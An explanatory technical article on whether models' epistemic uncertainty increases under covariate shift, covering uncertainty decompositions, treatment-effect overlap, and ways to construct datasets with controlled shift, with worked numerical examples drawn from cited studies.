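# Does a Model's Epistemic Uncertainty Rise under Covariate Shift? Building and Reading the Test

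## Covariate shift, epistemic uncertainty and the question being tested

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of a statistical model's inputs differs between training and use, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Researchers usually measure it as the disagreement among several models that all fit the training data. Many people expect this disagreement to grow as inputs become less familiar, because little constrains the models' predictions where training data are scarce. A user could then treat high disagreement as a warning. Whether uncertainty rises depends on the model, the shift and what one means by "rising".

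*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models trained on one group of patients predict outcomes in another. It uses five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, which together had 1,513 patients with usable outcomes. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. For each trial, the researchers fitted a penalised regression on 217 predictors, such as psychiatric history, symptom scores and blood tests, to predict remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy among patients who remitted and its accuracy among those who did not, so guessing gives 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients they were trained on, 0.60 on held-out patients from the same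 trial and 0.54 on patients from a different trial, where only three of the 20 pairings were above chance.

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting, since the patients came from the same trial. Only the further fall to 0.54 coincides with the change of population. Chekroud and colleagues suggest several causes for this further fall. The training trial may have covered a narrower range of patients, the records may lack facts that distinguish one patient from another, and the trials may have differed in recruitment or treatment protocol. An uncertainty estimate could respond to a narrow range of training patients, but it is much less likely to respond to the other causes.

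### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write $x$ for the covariates, the recorded facts about a case, and $y$ for the outcome. Covariate shift means

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

Under concept shift, $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$. Moving a model from a trial of adults to a trial of teenagers is covariate shift if age is among the covariates and affects recovery the same way in both trials. It is concept shift if the new trial also follows a different protocol that isn't recorded as a covariate, because patients with identical records can then have different chances of recovery in the two trials.

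A single unrecorded variable can make the difference. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* discusses the COAG trial, which compared two ways of dosing the blood thinner warfarin, by a genetic algorithm and by clinical information alone. The algorithm took no account of gene variants specific to people of African ancestry. Among African American participants, genetic dosing lowered the share of time spent in the therapeutic range by 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.01). Among the other participants the share rose by 2.8 points, a change compatible with chance (p = 0.15). Call the missing variant $v$. Then

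$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_v p(y\mid x,v)\,p(v\mid x),$$

and if the variant is more common in one population, $p(y\mid x)$ changes even though the biology in $p(y\mid x,v)$ is the same everywhere. Two patients with the same recorded $x$ are the same input to every model of $x$, so no amount of disagreement among such models can tell them apart.

Covariate shift can be mild or severe. In a mild case, the test population contains the same kinds of patient in different proportions. Suppose 10 per cent of training patients are over 65, but 60 per cent of later patients are. The density ratio $w(x)=p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is then 6 for the older patients and 0.44 for the younger ones. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits Shimodaira (2000) with the usual correction, which weights each training case by this ratio so that the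 weighted sample matches the test population. If the training set is large, it may contain enough older patients to learn from.

In a severe case, the training set contains nobody over 65. The ratio then has a zero denominator for older patients, and no weighting of the training cases can represent them. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, describe this in terms of a distribution's support, roughly the region where it places any probability. Where the test support extends beyond the training support, $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$ can take any value without changing the training distribution, so nobody can estimate from data whether it equals $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$. Outside the training range, the claim that the outcome given $x$ stays the same is an assumption about the process that generates outcomes, and only someone who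 built that process can guarantee it.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks with more data of the right kind. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a taxonomy for physicists who use machine learning, that the border between the two often depends on the model. A die roll is random in a model that ignores the die's exact motion and predictable in one that includes it. Likewise, the effects of the missing warfarin variant count as noise for any model without that variable.

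For a numerical outcome, the law of total variance separates the two kinds. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of one model among the many that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the noise that the models predict, averaged over models. The epistemic part is the variance of their mean predictions.

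For example, four networks might each predict a noise variance of 1. If their mean predictions for a familiar patient are 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, the epistemic part is 0.005 and the total is 1.005. If their mean predictions for an unfamiliar patient are 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is still 6 and the aleatoric part is still 1, but the epistemic part is 5 and the total is 6. A user who saw only the average prediction would see no difference between the two patients.

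For a choice among classes, the usual measure is the mutual information between the outcome and the model parameters. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this family of definitions as the most widely used. It rests on entropy $H$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin:

$$\underbrace{I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal{D}]}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

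With two models that predict the probability of remission, the values in bits are as follows.

| Predictions of the two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Two models that both predict 0.5 have the same average prediction, and so the same total uncertainty, as two models that predict 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second pair has any epistemic uncertainty, because its models disagree. When both models predict 0.9, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

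### What the word "epistemic" should cover

Both formulas measure disagreement among models, but researchers dispute whether epistemic uncertainty should mean only that. Haußmann and colleagues divide it into four components: variation between training runs on the same data, variation between samples of data, bias from a family of models that cannot represent the truth, and domain shift. They define the domain-shift component as a distance between the distributions of $y$ given $x$ in training and in use. Read literally, this definition measures concept shift, since under pure covariate shift the two distributions are equal and the distance is zero. Their verbal explanation is broader and includes applying a model outside the region its data covered. They write that it is "method-dependent" whether an estimator reports more uncertainty in such a region, because most procedures are calibrated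 only for test cases from the training distribution.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, list five sources, again including distribution shift, and argue that existing estimators capture only some of them. Their running example is a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starts. The networks share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects variation between training runs but misses variation between samples and any error that all the networks share. In a simulated example, the true curve is hard to learn at the left of its range, where the outcome has almost no noise. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, stops the networks from following the curve there. They agree on a wrong answer, so the epistemic estimate stays low and the misfit appears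 in the aleatoric estimate.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, propose treating unfamiliarity as a third kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty, rather than as part of epistemic uncertainty. Domain uncertainty depends on the density $p(x\mid\mathcal{D})$ of the input. As evidence, they trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five showed a house number. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the familiar photographs. This is a harsher test than covariate shift, because a house number has no correct label among animals and vehicles. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is difficult to put into practice, because accurate densities for inputs such as images are very hard to estimate.

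In 2017 Kendall and Gal, whose work popularized the two terms in machine learning, wrote that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues call this implication misleading. The formulas support this criticism to the extent that neither contains $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so a rise under covariate shift does not follow from the definition. That is a good reason to keep the narrow meaning of epistemic uncertainty, disagreement among models that fit the training data, because if the term meant unfamiliarity, the rise would be true by definition and there would be nothing to test.

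### Treatment effects and overlap

A model of remission predicts one outcome per patient, whereas a treatment recommendation needs a comparison of two. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y^1$ with the treatment and $Y^0$ without it. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is their expected difference for units with covariates $x$:

$$\mathrm{CATE}(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y^1-Y^0\mid X=x]=\mu^1(x)-\mu^0(x),$$

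where $\mu^1$ and $\mu^0$ are the expected outcomes with and without treatment. Real data contain only the outcome under the option that each patient received, so nobody can check a CATE estimate against the truth. Semi-synthetic benchmarks avoid the problem by joining real covariates to simulated outcomes. One of them is IHDP, with 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program. Because the true effect is known for every unit, one can compute the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects, or PEHE, the mean squared error of the CATE estimates:

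$$\mathrm{PEHE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CATE}}(x_i)-\mathrm{CATE}(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Papers usually report the square root of PEHE. If two children have true effects of 4 and 0 and a model estimates 2 for both, its average effect is exactly right. Its PEHE is still 4, and the square root is 2.

*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) builds a shifted version of IHDP and describes two ways in which a treatment recommendation can lack support. The training data may include nobody of the patient's age or gender, which is covariate shift. Or it may include many similar patients, none of whom received the treatment in question, which is a failure of overlap. Overlap requires the propensity score $p(t=1\mid x)$, the probability of treatment for units with covariates $x$, to stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for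 some small $\eta>0$.

Jesson and colleagues show that a failure of overlap is itself a covariate shift for one of the two outcome models. The model $\mu^1$ learns only from treated patients, but a CATE estimate needs its prediction for everyone. By Bayes' rule, the density of its training data is

$$p(x\mid t=1)=\frac{p(t=1\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(t=1)}.$$

When the propensity score is near zero, this density is also near zero, however common such patients are in the population. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients received the treatment, and that 100 of the 1,000 are over 80, of whom only one received it. Patients over 80 then make up 100 of the 1,000 patients in the population, 99 of the 500 used to train $\mu^0$, and one of the 500 used to train $\mu^1$. The density ratio for $\mu^1$ at these patients is 50. In general, the ratio is $p(t=1)/p(t=1\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the propensity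 score approaches zero. $\mu^0$ has the corresponding problem when the score is near 1.

The argument assumes ignorability, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. Without it, treated and untreated patients with the same covariates $x$ can differ in their expected outcomes under treatment, and $\mu^1$ is then subject to concept shift as well as covariate shift.

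To measure epistemic uncertainty about the effect, Jesson and colleagues apply the law of total variance to $Y^1-Y^0$ and keep the term that comes from disagreement between parameter values. Expanded, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu^1_\theta(x)-\mu^0_\theta(x)]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu^1_\theta(x)]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu^0_\theta(x)]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta[\mu^1_\theta(x),\mu^0_\theta(x)].$$

If the predictions for an 80-year-old have a variance of 5 with treatment and 0.005 without it, and vary independently, the CATE has a variance of 5.005, so a lack of data in one group is enough to make the effect uncertain. The covariance matters when the two outcome models share layers of a network. If a network that predicts a higher than average outcome with treatment also predicts one that is higher by the same amount without it, the deviations cancel when the outcomes are subtracted. The CATE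 can then have a small epistemic variance even though both outcomes have a large one.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether epistemic uncertainty rises under covariate shift can mean three different things, and the answers need not agree.

A rise in epistemic uncertainty under covariate shift can simply mean that its average is higher in the test population. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports such a rise for a model trained on one group of patients, the ADNI cohort, and tested on 300 patients from another, OASIS-3. Mean epistemic uncertainty in OASIS-3 was 1.34 times its ADNI level for a clinical rating of dementia, 1.21 times for a short test of mental function and 1.47 times for the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed within 10 per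 cent of its ADNI level.

An average can also fall under covariate shift, and rightly so. Once training is over, a model's epistemic uncertainty $u(x)$ is a fixed function of the input. A shift within the training range changes only how often each $x$ occurs, so the change in the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[u(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[u(x)]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{train}}\big(w(x),u(x)\big).$$

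The average rises exactly when uncertainty tends to be higher where the density ratio is higher. Suppose that $u$ is 0.2 for patients under 65 and 0.5 for those 65 and over. When the share of older patients goes from 10 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 0.23 to 0.38. If the model is instead used at a clinic with no older patients, the average falls to 0.20. This is also covariate shift, so a test that required a rise would fail a sound model.

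An alarm has to work on individual cases, so one may ask instead whether individual shifted cases have higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. The ratio of average uncertainties does not determine the AUROC. Suppose that every familiar patient has an uncertainty of 1 and the ratio is 1.47. If every shifted patient has an uncertainty of 1.47, the groups separate perfectly and the AUROC is 1. If 90% of shifted patients have an uncertainty of 1 and the other 10% have 5.7, the ratio is the same but the AUROC is only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

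Neither comparison involves the accuracy of the predictions, but a user mostly wants to know whether uncertainty rises where the error rises. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods on shifted data, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) want predictions to become more uncertain as shift increases, "assuming shift degrades accuracy". That assumption can fail, because some relations continue unchanged beyond the training range, and a model that has learned one of them may predict unfamiliar cases well. High uncertainty on those cases would make the model defer needlessly, withholding a prediction so that a person can decide.

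Even when uncertainty and error both rise, they may not rise in proportion. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) examines deep ensembles that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, under projected climate change. At each forecast horizon, higher epistemic uncertainty went with worse forecasts. But the relative increase in uncertainty varied across horizons in a different pattern from the loss in forecast quality.

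For treatment effects, a short identity shows how far apart the two can be. Let $\tau_\theta(x)$ be one network's estimate of the effect, $\bar\tau(x)$ the average over networks and $\tau(x)$ the true effect. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\tau_\theta(x)-\tau(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\tau_\theta(x)]+\big(\bar\tau(x)-\tau(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The squared term after it is the error of the averaged estimate, which is the one a user would act on, and the variance does not limit this error. If four networks estimate effects of 3, 5, 7 and 9, their variance is 5, but their average is exactly right if the true effect is 6. If they instead estimate 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 and the true effect is 2, the variance is 0.005 and the squared error is 16. An experiment can determine whether the two terms tend to be large for the same patients only if the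 true effect is known for every patient, including the shifted ones.

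## How to build a dataset with controlled covariate shift

In an experiment on covariate shift, the distribution of the outcome given $x$ must stay the same, and the true expected outcome must be known for every case. Varying the size of the shift also helps, because a single comparison cannot show whether uncertainty grows with the shift. The experiment needs an unshifted control with a training set of the same size, because epistemic uncertainty tends to rise when the training set shrinks.

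Recorded outcomes are an imperfect substitute for the truth because they contain noise. If $f(x)$ is the true expected outcome, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction and $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of the noise, then for a new case

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\mid x\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the noise variance is 4 for older patients and 1 for younger ones. Even a perfect model then has four times the squared error on older patients, and someone who saw only the recorded outcomes could mistake the extra noise for a failure under shift. An experimenter who simulates the outcomes chooses both $f$ and $\sigma^2$, so they can separate the noise from the model's own error.

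### Selecting cases by their covariates

The easiest way to keep the outcome relation fixed is to start from one pool of cases and choose which of them enter the training set. Let $s=1$ mark a chosen case. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x,s=1)=\frac{p(s=1\mid x,y)}{p(s=1\mid x)}\,p(y\mid x).$$

If the choice depends on $x$ alone, the fraction equals 1 and the selection produces pure covariate shift. If the choice also depends on the outcome, the relation between $x$ and the outcome changes. For example, if half of the patients with identical records recover, and recovered patients are twice as likely to enter the training set, two thirds of those who enter it will have recovered.

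*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to make varied synthetic tables for training a model of tabular data. It keeps the process that generates each table fixed and changes only how the rows are sampled. Sampling by feature values gives covariate shift, while sampling by label gives label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not.

The covariate used to select the training data must also be one of the model's inputs. Suppose that men recover with probability 0.8 and women with otherwise identical records recover with probability 0.4. Leaving women out of training creates covariate shift as long as the model receives each patient's sex. If the experimenter deletes that column, the same record has a recovery rate of 0.8 in training and 0.4 among the women in the test set, which is concept shift.

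### Leaving out a group or an interval

Deleting a group from the training set and keeping it in the test set produces the severe form of covariate shift. The shifted version of IHDP by Jesson and colleagues does this with the children of unmarried mothers. With a numerical covariate, one can delete an interval instead. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) did so in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using standard regression datasets from the public UCI repository. For each input, they sorted the cases by its value, held out the middle third as a test set and trained on the outer two thirds. A dataset with 11 inputs therefore gives 11 of these "gap splits".

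A gap split tests whether uncertainty rises between two regions of data. Removing the top third instead tests whether it rises beyond the data's edge. An experimenter may want both tests, since Foong and colleagues show that one common approximation can fail in the gap.

Gap splits also change the size of the training set. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) uses gap splits of a 1,599-wine dataset, which leave 1,067 wines for training and validation. The standard splits use 90 per cent of the data for training, or about 1,439 wines. Comparing uncertainty between the two kinds of split therefore mixes the effect of the gap with the effect of having about a quarter less data.

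A fair control removes the same number of training cases at random. Suppose a pool of 1,000 patients includes 250 smokers. One model trains on the 750 non-smokers, and the control trains on 750 patients drawn at random from the whole pool. Both make predictions for the same separate test patients. Suppose the first model's average uncertainty is 0.50 for smokers and 0.30 for non-smokers. If the control's average uncertainty for smokers is 0.48, most of that difference has a cause other than the shift, such as greater variety among smokers. The control is imperfect because it trains on only about 562 non-smokers, which may make its uncertainty for non-smokers slightly higher.

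The covariate chosen for the gap must also help predict the outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) makes gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the outcome, such as the amount of cement in a dataset on concrete strength. Its reasoning is that a model need not be more uncertain in a gap if the input is useless for prediction. Correlation is a rough guide, however, because an input with a U-shaped effect can strongly influence the outcome and still be uncorrelated with it.

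Even among useful inputs, removing a third of the cases produces a shift whose difficulty varies between datasets. Foong and colleagues scored models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to the true outcome. On the gap splits of three datasets, an ordinary network with no epistemic uncertainty did about as well as Bayesian methods. On the gap splits of the energy and naval datasets, it scored dozens or hundreds of units below the best method. One likely reason is that in some datasets, but not others, the other covariates can partly reveal what happens in the gap.

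To vary the size of the shift, an experimenter can keep a fraction $k$ of the group in the training set instead of deleting all of it. If the group makes up a share $g$ of the full population, which is also the test population, the density ratio for its members is

$$w=\frac{1-g+kg}{k}.$$

If 25 per cent of the original data are smokers, keeping half of them in the training set gives a ratio of 1.75 between their original share and their training share. Keeping a tenth gives 7.75, and keeping a hundredth gives about 75. Fixing the size of the training set in advance and filling the remaining places with non-smokers keeps that size constant.

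The earlier steps leave some smokers in the data, but the last step removes the few that remain. The data then contain no information about the effect of smoking, so a model's predictions for smokers may be accurate if that effect is small and badly wrong if it is large.

### Resampling with exponential weights

Exponential tilting keeps every kind of case and changes the proportions. The experimenter draws cases with probability proportional to

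$$w(x)=\exp(\beta^\top x),$$

where the vector $\beta$ has one entry per covariate. An entry of 0 applies no direct weight to that covariate, although its distribution may still move if it correlates with a tilted one. With an entry of 1, a case whose value is one unit higher is 2.72 times as likely to enter the sample.

For a single covariate with a standard normal distribution, completing the square shows what the tilt does:

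$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\beta x}=e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\beta)^2/2}.$$

The tilted distribution is normal with mean $\beta$ and an unchanged variance of 1, so the tilt moves the whole population by $\beta$ standard deviations. The unshifted control is $\beta=0$.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied a tilt to 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils, the cross-sectional shapes of wings. The outcome is the sound level and the five covariates describe the sound's frequency, the airfoil and the flow of air around it. In each of 5,000 repetitions, the researchers fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data. They used another quarter to choose a margin around its predictions large enough to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time, a procedure known as split conformal prediction. The remaining half was the unshifted test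 set. From this half they drew a shifted test set, a quarter as large, with

$$\beta=(-1,0,0,0,1).$$

The first entry favours low frequencies, and the last favours high displacement thickness, a measure of the slow-moving air near the surface.

The intervals contained 90.2 per cent of outcomes in the unshifted test set and 82.2 per cent in the shifted one. Since the shifted cases were drawn from the unshifted test set, the relation between covariates and sound level was the same in both. But the spread of the outcome varied with the two tilted covariates, so a margin that was right on average was too narrow for the cases that the tilt made more common. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the typical interval length was the same in both test sets, as it had to be, because the method adds the same margin to every prediction. Any other uncertainty measure that does not depend on $x$ will likewise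 not respond to covariate shift.

Tilting only the test set, as here, lets the experimenter use one trained model for both the shifted and unshifted tests, so the training size is the same for both. Tilting the training set requires a second model and a control training set of equal size. It also risks leakage, because sampling with replacement repeats cases, and resampling before the train-test split can put copies of the same case in both sets.

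Two tilts of the same data can test very different things. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) tilts the airfoil data by $\beta=(2,0,0,0,-3)$, which is stronger than the original tilt and in the opposite direction. If the outcome is noisy at one end of a covariate and predictable at the other, opposite tilts can have opposite effects on error. The strength of a tilt also depends on the covariates' units. A coefficient $\beta$ moves the mean of a normal covariate with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\beta\sigma$ standard deviations, so coefficients are comparable only when the covariates are standardised.

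Tilting cannot create cases that the pool lacks. A very strong tilt of a finite dataset produces many copies of its few most extreme cases, so the test result depends on which cases those happen to be. Some exponential tilts also change the relation between inputs and outcomes, so they are not covariate shifts. Choi (2026) studies one such form in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*.

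### Corrupting the inputs

Sorting photographs by the value of one pixel makes little sense, so researchers usually alter the test images instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a standard set of distortions, such as blur. In their comparison of uncertainty methods, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at five levels of intensity to two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose distorted version is called CIFAR-10-C. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits by increasing amounts.

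This recipe gives close control over severity. The training set stays the same, and the model's uncertainty on each distorted image can be compared with its uncertainty on the undistorted original, so a rise cannot come from a different choice of subjects in the test set.

The labels are the weak point because the experimenter copies them from the original images. A copied label is right only if the distortion leaves the correct answer unchanged, and a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Heavy blur can remove the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, which makes even the best possible prediction less certain. This extra uncertainty is aleatoric, but an experimenter who measures only total uncertainty may mistake it for epistemic uncertainty.

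Some distortions may also already appear in training through data augmentation. When training on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues added a four-pixel border to each image and cropped it at random, which moves its contents by up to four pixels. A test that moved images by a similar amount would largely repeat the training distribution.

For tabular data, Ovadia and colleagues used the Criteo dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the task is to predict whether someone clicks. Each example has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They gave each categorical value, or token, a fixed probability of being replaced with a random new one. A higher probability makes the shift more severe. The replacement roughly imitates how tokens appear and disappear over time.

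Replacing a token can turn into concept shift, because the click still reflects the original token. Suppose that a feature has two equally common tokens, A with a click rate of 40 per cent and B with a rate of 10 per cent. The experimenter replaces 75 per cent of tokens with a random draw from the two. Of the examples that now show B, 62.5 per cent had B originally and 37.5 per cent had A, so their click rate is

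$$0.625\times0.10+0.375\times0.40\approx0.21.$$

The model learned a rate of 10 per cent for B, and B is a familiar input. A token that never occurred in training would avoid this problem, but the Criteo model sorts tokens into a fixed number of buckets. One feature had only 14 buckets, so a new token would usually share a bucket with old ones, and the model would treat them as the same.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on newsgroup posts from ten of twenty topics and used posts from the other ten as shifted data. This is not covariate shift, because no answer the model can give is right for the shifted posts. The same is true of house numbers shown to CIFAR-10 models.

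### Splitting by hospital, place or time

Naturally occurring splits are closest to what happens when someone uses a model in a new setting. WILDS and Shifts are two collections of such splits. WILDS includes images from different hospitals, and Shifts includes tabular tasks. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from real tables, each split by domain. The tasks include hospital readmission of diabetic patients, split by where the patients came from, and voting, split by region. The drop in a well-tuned baseline model's accuracy ranged from 1.25 percentage points, on a task about income, to 34.49 points, on one that predicts pupils' answers at unfamiliar schools.

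The experimenter chooses the domain but does not control what changes with it. Gardner and colleagues write that nearly all real shifts are unknown mixtures of covariate, label and concept shift. For TableShift, they kept only tasks on which the accuracy of strong baselines changed significantly under the shift. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often a model's uncertainty rises when its accuracy barely changes.

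If accuracy falls after a natural split, one can ask how much of the fall comes from different cases and how much from a different outcome relation. Let $Z_0(x)$ be a model's expected loss on cases with covariates $x$ in the old population and $Z_1(x)$ its expected loss in the new one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the total change as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{outcome shift}}.$$

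For example, a model might have an error rate of 10 per cent for younger patients and 30 per cent for older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 10 to 60 per cent at the new clinic, covariate shift raises the overall error rate from 12 to 22 per cent. If the error rate for older patients also rises to 40 per cent there, concept shift adds another 6 points, bringing the overall rate to 28 per cent.

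This calculation needs old cases that resemble the new ones, because otherwise there is no data from which to estimate $Z_0(x)$. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore compared the outcome relation only where the two populations overlap. They reweighted the cases to a shared distribution proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the old density and $q(x)$ the new one. This is small wherever either density is small. They built the WhyShift collection from census and traffic data, mostly split by place, and examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for most of the fall in 80 per cent of the pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2 per cent according to their detailed results.

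| Change of population | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income in California, younger to older (built by resampling) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues designed the last shift to be a covariate shift. They drew 80 per cent of the training cases from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions in the test set. A sound method should give a share of 0 per cent for this shift, and theirs did, which is some reason to trust it on the natural shifts.

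Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the same study to eight datasets and 172 pairs in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised in 2025), and again found concept shift to be the most common type. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing variables. Tables of personal data omit much of what determines an outcome, such as local economic conditions, and the omitted facts differ between places. A photograph usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, so concept shift should be rarer in image data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) starts from the same contrast and assembles a further 7,650 shifts between places from three census datasets.

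The evidence is mixed. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop in accuracy and either covariate shift or concept shift. The drop did correlate with the change in the label distribution (0.71). But since $p(y)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$, either type of shift can change the label distribution, so this correlation does not distinguish them. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might explain most of what remained. The WhyShift percentages apply to pairs with large drops in accuracy, so they may overstate how common concept shift is among natural shifts in general.

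Splits by time may come closer to covariate shift than splits by place. Liu and colleagues found covariate shift prominent only in their split by time, though that was a single dataset. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports an argument that tables should, as a rule, be split by time because all tabular data are inherently temporal. An experimenter who finds low epistemic uncertainty after any natural shift should estimate how much of the shift is concept shift before blaming the uncertainty method, because disagreement among models that take only $x$ as input cannot reveal concept shift.

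### Measuring the size of the shift

A density ratio is hard to read directly because it differs from case to case. The effective sample size summarises it in one number. For $n$ training cases with density ratios $w(x_i)$, the usual formula is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^2}.$$

If all the ratios are equal, $\hat n=n$. If one case has nearly all the weight, $\hat n$ is close to 1. Roughly, $\hat n$ is the number of cases from the test population that would be as informative as the weighted training set. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this interpretation in the airfoil experiment. Weighting the data by the density ratio restored the average coverage to 90.8 per cent, but coverage varied more between repetitions than it had without shift. When they ran the unweighted method on the unshifted test set with only $\hat n$ cases for choosing the margin,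 coverage varied by almost the same amount as it had with weighting.

For the tilted normal distribution, the effective fraction has a simple form. A standard normal variable satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta x}]=e^{\beta^2/2}$ and $\mathbb{E}[e^{2\beta x}]=e^{2\beta^2}$, so in a large sample

$$\frac{\hat n}{n}\approx\frac{\big(e^{\beta^2/2}\big)^2}{e^{2\beta^2}}=e^{-\beta^2}.$$

| Tilt $\beta$ | Mean after the tilt | Effective fraction | Effective cases out of 1,000 | AUROC of the best classifier |
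|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 779 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 368 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.92 |

The fraction falls quickly, and it falls faster when several covariates shift at once. For ten independent covariates, each with a tilt of only 0.5, it is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08, so shifts that look mild individually can together leave very little relevant data.

At strong tilts, the formula can give too high a value when computed from a sample. With $\beta=2$, the sum of squared weights depends mainly on cases near $x=4$, but only about 3 in 100,000 draws from a standard normal distribution exceed 4. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, and the computed $\hat n$ will then exceed the exact value of about 18. The experimenter who built the shift can use the exact value instead.

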